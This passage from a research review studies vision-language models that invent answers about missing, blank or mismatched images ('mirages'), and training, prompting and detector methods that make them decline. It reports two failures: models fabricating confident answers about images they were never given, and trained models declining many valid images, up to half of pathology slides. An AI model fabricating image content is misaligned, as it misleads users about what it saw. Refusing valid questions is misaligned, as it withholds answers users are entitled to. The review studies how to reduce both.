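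Training worked when the question stayed the same and the image determined whether the model should answer. The wrong images didn't have to be carefully chosen. When the researchers replaced them with random images from the training set, the mirage rate was 5.8%. The exact wording of the refusals was also unimportant, since using a single refusal sentence for all three kinds of invalid image gave a rate of 5.5%.

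A model can learn this quickly. After 200 training steps of four examples each, the mirage rate had fallen to 7.4%. If 800 examples can change the behaviour this much, a small difference in training data could lead two developers to produce very different models, and that difference might not appear in a technical report.

The generic refusals came from only 36 templates, and a richer set might have carried over better. All these comparisons used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models. Repeating the main comparisons with two more seeds gave similar results (77.3% to 80.7% for generic refusals and 4.2% to 12.5% for all four kinds), but nobody has repeated them on another model.

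### The cost on valid images

Training a model to decline also makes it decline when it shouldn't. False abstention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, and the rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
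| Seed 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed 3 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid images, which suggests that they learned similar things but ended up with different thresholds for declining. Both refusal sentences begin with the same token, so the researchers tested this after training by adding a constant b to that token's score at the first step. With b = −1.79, the model declines only if that token was at least six times as probable as the best alternative before the adjustment, because e^1.79 ≈ 6.

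On the 500-question set, this adjustment cut false abstention for seed 2 from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When seeds 0 and 2 were matched on false abstention, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.1 before. Most of the variation between runs therefore comes from where the threshold falls, which a developer can change without retraining.

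The trade-off remains, and it is worst where images look alike. In the preliminary study, the adapters declined 49% of valid pathology images, 5% of scanned documents and no scene-text images. Each figure is based on 39 questions. The benchmarks with the most false abstentions also tended to have the most mirages when the model was shown a wrong image of the same kind; a model that can't tell two tissue slides apart will make both mistakes.

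The accuracy figures understate the loss from unnecessary refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly more accurate on average after TIDE than before it, but in the ablations, training on valid images alone raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, while training on all four kinds of image raised it only to 51.8%. Training also taught the model the benchmarks' style of answer, which offset some of the loss.

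TIDE may cause less false abstention in larger models. The false abstention rate after TIDE was 6.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 4.6% in the 72B model, with mirage rates of about 10% in both. Each model was trained only once, so given the spread at 7B, the difference could be due to chance.

### Asking for a direct answer

Prompt wording can matter as much as training. The researchers told the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly from the image, to give only the letter if there were options, and not to explain. Its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%, and from 24.6% to 84.8% for unrelated images.

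Part of that rise follows from the required format, which doesn't allow objections. Its size also depends on which model judges the answers. In a pilot with 100 questions, the rate rose from 45.7% to 92.0% with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but from 50.3% to 71.0% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Even so, the result supports the earlier suggestion that asking for a bare number "and no explanation" suppressed refusals in OneScene-Bench. Benchmarks often ask for short answers to make scoring easier, so they may be testing models under the condition where the models are least likely to object.

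After TIDE, the same instruction raised the mirage rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. The trained model declined even though this broke the required format, as Gemma-4-31B did in OneScene-Bench.

The two sentences about relying on the visual evidence made mirages more common in the study by Asadi and colleagues, but they reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 44.7% to 31.2%. The earlier test removed the images and used much larger models, so either difference could explain the reversal.

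### Catching mirages without retraining

A separate program can check whether an image fits the question and withhold the answer if it doesn't. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built such a check from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, they compare every patch with the question and average the ten best matches. If the picture is relevant, these matches should get stronger in the later layers. The final score is

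$$S = 0.50\,c + 0.25\,l + 0.15\,g + 0.10\,s$$

where c is the overall match between image and question, l is the average match in the later half of the layers, g is the gain from the earlier half to the later half, and s is the slope across all layers. The check accepts an image if the score is high enough, and it needs no training.

Miah and colleagues report that this check accepted invalid images in 7.5% of all inputs. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid, so this was about 10% of the invalid images. Adding a detector for blank pictures, the vision-language model's own assessment and a trained classifier lowered the share of invalid images accepted to between 8% and 10%, depending on the model. These figures are not directly comparable with the TIDE figures, because they count the detector's decisions rather than judged replies.

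The TIDE researchers compared their method with other detectors on the same questions. The closest in performance was a simple filter based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and text fit together. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the filter and the trained model both had a mirage rate of 6.0%. The filter had slightly lower false abstention (25.8% against 29.2%), but the trained model answered more valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%), because a filter can only discard answers. On the larger test, when the two had equal rates of false abstention, the trained model produced clearly fewer mirages in nine of 13 comparable runs, and the filter produced clearly fewer in one.

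Prompting alone was also surprisingly effective, but it caused more false abstention. Instructing the original model to abstain when the image didn't support an answer reduced its mirage rate to 7.0%, with 38.0% false abstention. Asking it first whether the image supported the question reduced the mirage rate to 0.8%, but the model then failed to answer 71.4% of the valid questions. The original model can therefore decline invalid images when told to. Much of TIDE's effect is on how readily the model declines without being told to, and how well it separates valid images from invalid ones.

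### Training a model to manage without the image

Many questions don't need an image, so declining isn't always the right response when one is missing. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only exam questions in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*. The model got 39.8% right, compared with 53.9% for Vicuna, the language model it was built from. It was also overconfident, with an average gap of 42 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

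The researchers trained a small module that reads the question and produces vectors to replace the missing image tokens, and they kept the rest of the model fixed. Training on 2,000 exam questions raised accuracy to 62.2% and reduced the confidence gap to about 4 points. That accuracy is well above Vicuna's, so the module probably learned something about answering exam questions as well as how to compensate for the missing image.

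A second experiment suggests that the presence of an image matters in itself. When the researchers replaced photographs with written descriptions, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%. They then had an image generator draw a new picture from each description, and accuracy recovered to 84.4%. The new pictures could not contain any information about the photographs that the descriptions lacked, so the model evidently used that information better as an image than as text.

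The module deliberately supplies a plausible image from the question alone, which is the cause of mirages according to the TIDE theory. This is harmless and apparently helpful for a history question, but for a question about a particular patient's X-ray, it would encourage the model to answer when it should decline. A developer who wants the model to answer the first kind of question and decline the second would need training examples that distinguish questions that don't need an image from questions that do. Neither study trained a model on that distinction.

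## Architecture or training: what could explain the difference between families

When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image, Qwen2.5-VL often denied that an image was present, but LLaVA-OneVision did not. They list this difference among their study's limitations and write that isolating the part of the architecture or training responsible "is not trivial". The developers' accounts of the two families help narrow down the cause but omit some of the most important details.

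### The two recipes

Despite their different names, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision both have decoders that started as text-only models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The table draws on the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* and *LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The prompt orders come from the fruit experiment.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting language model | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2 |
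| Visual encoder | New, trained from scratch | SigLIP, an existing encoder |
| Projector | Two-layer network, one token per four patches | Two-layer network, normally one token per patch |
| Position encoding | Separate numbers for time, row and column | No reported change to Qwen2's single running count |
| Resolution | Close to the picture's own size | Crops of 384 by 384 pixels, plus a reduced copy of the whole picture |
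| Prompt order | System message, puzzle, instruction, image | Image, puzzle, instruction |
| Amount of training | 4.1 trillion tokens, then about 2 million fine-tuning examples | About 9.4 million examples in four phases, some used twice |
| Kinds of data | Captions, web pages, scanned text, object locations, video, screen control | Captions, scanned text, charts, maths, sets of images, video |
| Text-only share of fine-tuning | 50% | 14% in the single-image phase, 6% in the last phase |
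| Preference training | Yes | None reported |

The amounts of training are hard to compare because one developer counts tokens and the other counts examples. Even if every LLaVA-OneVision example had used the maximum number of image tokens, the total would be only about 52 billion image tokens.

Preference training shows a model pairs of replies and makes it more likely to produce the better one in each pair. Qwen2.5-VL's developers used a form of this called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Li and colleagues leave "better preference learning" to future work.

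The two accounts also differ in how much they disclose. The Qwen report names kinds of data but gives no full list of datasets or their sizes, and it doesn't describe the preference pairs. Some of Qwen's data came from in-house collections, purchased datasets and online queries. Li and colleagues list every fine-tuning dataset with its number of examples, although company policy prevented them from releasing some user data and some data made with OpenAI's models.

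### Examples with a missing image

Neither account describes training examples in which a user refers to a missing image and the model replies that there isn't one. The Qwen report comes closest, explaining that web pages with both images and text help the model keep its language skills when images are missing. But a model can answer text-only questions well without detecting that an expected image is missing.

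The Qwen data may contain such examples by accident, since people who send online queries sometimes forget to attach a picture. The developers also used reward models, which score replies, to check whether answers properly used the picture. This filtering could have removed replies that invented a picture, which would have made denial more likely, but the report doesn't say what the filters removed.

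LLaVA-OneVision's list includes two small datasets that teach something related. One has 6,614 questions from VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people, some of which don't show what the person asked about. The other has 10,500 examples from LRV-Instruction, the set of false claims about valid pictures that the TIDE researchers also tried. Together they make up about 0.5% of the single-image phase. Li and colleagues also deleted around ten text examples that happened to contain the image placeholder tag, so that the tag would never appear without an image.

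Both families therefore had some training in reporting that something is absent, so that alone can't explain why only one of them denies that an image was provided. Li and colleagues have released most of their fine-tuning data, so anyone could search it for replies such as "no image provided", but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen2.5-VL.

The TIDE experiments also provide evidence against the idea that Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to notice missing images. The original model declined none of the HallusionBench questions that have no picture. General knowledge is enough to answer many of these, so declining wasn't always the right response, but if training had taught the model to report missing images in general, at least a few denials should have appeared. Its denials when its attention was blocked may come from something less specific, such as a habit of writing "not applicable"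 when it has nothing to put in a required slot.

### Learning to guess

The published training data may explain why LLaVA-OneVision guesses, while Qwen2.5-VL issues denials. Li and colleagues added a standard instruction to many of their datasets, most often to answer with a single word or phrase. The datasets with that instruction contain about 716,000 examples, or 22% of the single-image phase. Others have instructions to answer with only a letter, or with yes or no. Training on these examples gives a model a lot of practice at naming something immediately but very little at objecting to the question.

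The TIDE experiments support this explanation. After brief training on valid images, mostly with short answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered almost every question about an invalid image. LLaVA-OneVision may therefore have learned to guess, even if Qwen2.5-VL was never specifically trained to deny.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a problem for this explanation because its training also included many short-answer questions, yet it made up far fewer answers about black images than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. This is possibly because its data included 15,131 requests from users of a public demo, with new answers written by GPT-4V. Those answers may have taught the model to comment on a picture before answering, but nobody has tested this.

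### What a total block rules out

During a total block, the decoder gets no information from the image tokens. The encoder and projector can influence the decoder only through those tokens, so they have no direct effect on the word the model writes at that step. Replacing SigLIP with Qwen's encoder, for example, would not change the word. The choice between "not" and "banana" must depend on the text of the prompt, the positions of the tokens and the decoder's weights.

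This argument has a gap if Gupta and colleagues didn't rescale the remaining attention weights, because the sum of those weights would then depend on how much attention the image tokens had received before they were blocked. In the earlier three-token example the sum is 0.33, but it would be 0.58 if the image token's score had been 1 instead of 2. The sum could therefore carry a trace of the image to the decoder, though that would be a strange cause for a denial.

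The encoder and projector could still matter indirectly, because they shaped the decoder's weights during training and supply the information that lets a model recover once the block ends. The number of image tokens also differs, since a 768 by 768 pixel picture becomes 729 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 3,645 in LLaVA-OneVision. However, the two 7B models gave the image almost the same share of their attention in the spatial task, so blocking probably removes a similar amount of attention from each.

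Position encoding is the main architectural difference that could have a direct effect while attention is blocked. In the Qwen2.5-VL prompts, the image lies between the instruction and the answer. A single running count would place the instruction and answer hundreds of positions apart, but numbering the image by row and column keeps them much closer. This might help the model draw on the instruction and follow it more closely, but it isn't clear why that would lead the model to deny the image.

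### Differences in the prompts

The prompts are another possible cause, separate from architecture and training. They differed in the order and in the markers around the image, and only the Qwen2.5-VL prompts contained a system message, a general instruction placed before the user's text. Zhang and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash that such messages can affect refusals even when they seem harmless.

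The order of the instruction and the image could matter because it determines whether total blocking changes the instruction's vectors. In the Qwen2.5-VL prompts, the instruction comes before the image, so its vectors stay the same. In the LLaVA-OneVision prompts, it comes after the image, so the model has to process it again in a state that never occurs in ordinary training. A model may be more likely to object when its instruction is intact.

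If so, LLaVA-OneVision should deny more often under lazy blocking, which leaves the instruction intact. The 0.5B model did, but Gupta and colleagues don't report whether the 7B model did too. Lazy blocking also leaves the 7B model with information about the fruit, which should make denials less likely.

Prompt order can't be the whole explanation. Both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL received the text before the image, but the 7B model denied the image three times as often as the 3B model. The LLaVA-OneVision models also shared a prompt order, but one mostly answered with words from the puzzle while the other mostly guessed bananas.

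### Starting model, size and chance

The difference may predate training on images. If Qwen2.5 tends to object when a text refers to a missing picture, and Qwen2 tends to answer as if the picture were there, the vision-language models built on them could have inherited those tendencies. Gupta and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B only on pairs of texts, with nothing missing, so their results aren't evidence either way.

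Inheritance could also explain why denial rates differ between the 3B and 7B sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, because each size started from a different text-only model. The 3B model also has 36 layers, while the 7B model has 28 wider ones. Features the whole family shares, such as the amount of training before fine-tuning, can't alone explain the difference.

Chance could also explain the difference, since changing only the random seed greatly changed how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined valid images after TIDE. If Alibaba repeated its whole training process, the new 7B model might deny images much more or much less often than the released one.

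The 927 replies per model are strong evidence that these four models differ, but the evidence that the families differ is weak because each family has only two models. If the four denial rates had been assigned to the models at random, the two highest would have fallen in the same family one time in three.

### Why released models can't separate the causes

Let d(A, T) be the denial rate of a model with design A and training T, and let Q stand for Qwen2.5-VL and L for LLaVA-OneVision. For the 7B models, the fruit experiment gives d(Q, Q) = 44.2% and d(L, L) = 0.5%. The difference of 43.7 points is the sum of two effects:

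$$d(Q,Q) - d(L,L) = \underbrace{\left[d(Q,Q) - d(L,Q)\right]}_{\text{effect of design}} + \underbrace{\left[d(L,Q) - d(L,L)\right]}_{\text{effect of training}}$$

The middle term, d(L, Q), is the denial rate of a model with LLaVA-OneVision's design and Qwen2.5-VL's training. No such model exists. If its rate were 44.2%, training would explain the whole difference, and if it were 0.5%, design would explain it.

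Even that number might not settle the question, because the calculation can also go through d(Q, L), which is Qwen's design with LLaVA's training. Suppose both missing rates were 0.5%. All 43.7 points would then count as an effect of design by the first route and of training by the second, although the model would need both Qwen's design and Qwen's training to deny. Adding the prompt as a third factor makes eight combinations, of which the experiment covers two.

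*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* shows that suitable examples can make models of both fusion designs decline, so a special architecture isn't necessary. It doesn't fill in the missing combinations, however. The researchers also built those examples specifically to make models decline, and there is no evidence that Alibaba used anything similar, so such examples may not explain the behaviour of Alibaba's models.

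The same extra training also narrowed the range of mirage rates across models from 43 points to 15. This doesn't show that training matters more than design, because rates close to zero have little room to differ. In relative terms the gap grew, with the highest rate about twice the lowest before the extra training and about six times the lowest afterwards.

Comparing generations of one family raises the same difficulty. Qwen3-VL refuses to answer about black images far more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but *To See or To Please* acknowledges that its data can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of other changes between the two models.

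### Comparisons that hold something constant

Hong and Quan, who ran the black-image study, also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO, without changing its architecture. They used 3,087 pairs in which the preferred reply came from the real picture and the rejected reply from a black one. They wanted the model to stop making up answers about black images, but the rate of made-up answers rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. Accuracy on real pictures fell by one percentage point.

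Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorised the preferred text without learning to rely on the picture. The training pairs suggest another explanation, because Hong and Quan selected them with their old rule for Visual Sycophancy, which wrongly included refusals. In the main test of this model, the old rule labelled 72.4% of cases as Visual Sycophancy, and the corrected rule reclassified most of these, 46.9% of all cases, as refusals. If the training pairs were similar, about two thirds of the rejected replies were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model not to refuse.

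A second attempt had a different effect. When Hong and Quan trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over made-up answers, it became uniformly cautious on questions about whether an object was present, and its accuracy fell by 10.7 points.

Preference training can therefore make the same model much less willing to refuse or more cautious, depending on the preference pairs. It is a strong candidate explanation because it is also one of the clearest differences between the two training recipes. But without knowing what Qwen2.5-VL's preference pairs rewarded, we cannot tell whether they encouraged denial.

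Zhang and colleagues list six differences between the commercial and open models in their study, including training, visual encoder and the company's own filters. To test the effect of software and filters, they ran Gemma-3-12B both on a commercial service and on their own machines. Refusal rates differed by at most three points between the two setups, and attaching a blank picture raised them by seven points in both. For this model, the increase must come from the weights.

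Other studies hold the training data constant. *What Transfers from Text to Vision* (2026) studies how language skills carry over to visual tasks. It trains all its models on examples from one open dataset, Infinity-MM, using LLaVA-OneVision's design and code. Böhle and colleagues also held the data constant when they compared inserted image tokens with cross-attention. Neither study measured whether models deny seeing an image when their attention to it is blocked, but both show that researchers outside the large companies can run this kind of controlled experiment.

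### Tests that would separate the causes

Five tests could narrow down the cause, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it changes | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of image and text for both families | The prompt | Denials follow the order |
| Give the fruit prompt without a picture to the text-only Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | The starting language model | Qwen2.5 denies and Qwen2 guesses |
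| Block attention in versions saved at different stages of training | The training completed so far | Denials appear or disappear at one stage |
| Fine-tune LLaVA-OneVision-7B on absent-image examples, then block attention | The training data | The model starts to deny |
| Train both designs on the same data | The design | One design denies more |

Reversing the order of image and text in the prompts requires no training. If LLaVA-OneVision-7B began to deny seeing an image when the image came last, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B began to guess when it came first, the prompt would explain most of the supposed family difference. The researchers would first have to check that the models still name the fruit when their attention isn't blocked. LLaVA-OneVision's training included images placed among text, so the new order shouldn't be completely unfamiliar. The researchers should also vary the system message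 and the image markers separately from the order.

The third test is already possible for LLaVA-OneVision. Hugging Face's *LLaVA-Onevision* collection has two versions of each model size, one from the end of the single-image phase and one from the end of training. The final 7B model almost never denies seeing an image, so the test could show only whether the earlier version did.

The more informative test would use Qwen2.5-VL models saved before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after preference training. Because a model saved before fine-tuning may not follow instructions well, researchers should compare the probability of "not" with that of a fruit's name at the blocked step instead of relying on complete replies.

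Fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision-7B with absent-image examples would also take fairly little compute, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its behaviour after only 800 examples. A second copy should get the same amount of training on valid images alone, to test whether any change comes from the absent-image examples. If only the first copy denied seeing an image when its attention to the image was blocked, that would show that LLaVA-OneVision's design allows denial.

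If the first copy declined missing images but still guessed under blocking, it might have learned to react to the absence of image tokens, since blocking leaves those tokens in place. Researchers could also try the reverse and train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LLaVA-OneVision's short-answer data. If its denials disappeared, that would support the idea that such data teaches a model to guess.

The last test comes closest to a direct answer. Outside researchers could train both the Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision designs on LLaVA-OneVision's published data, starting from the same text-only model and using the same prompts. This would give a version of the missing d(Q, L). Each design would need several runs with different seeds, because a single pair of models could differ by chance.

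If the model with Qwen's design still denied images far more often, the design would be enough to cause a difference. If both models guessed, Qwen's denials would have to depend on its training or starting model, perhaps in combination with its design. Testing whether the design also matters would require the other missing combination, LLaVA-OneVision's design with Qwen2.5-VL's training, and only Alibaba has the data for that.
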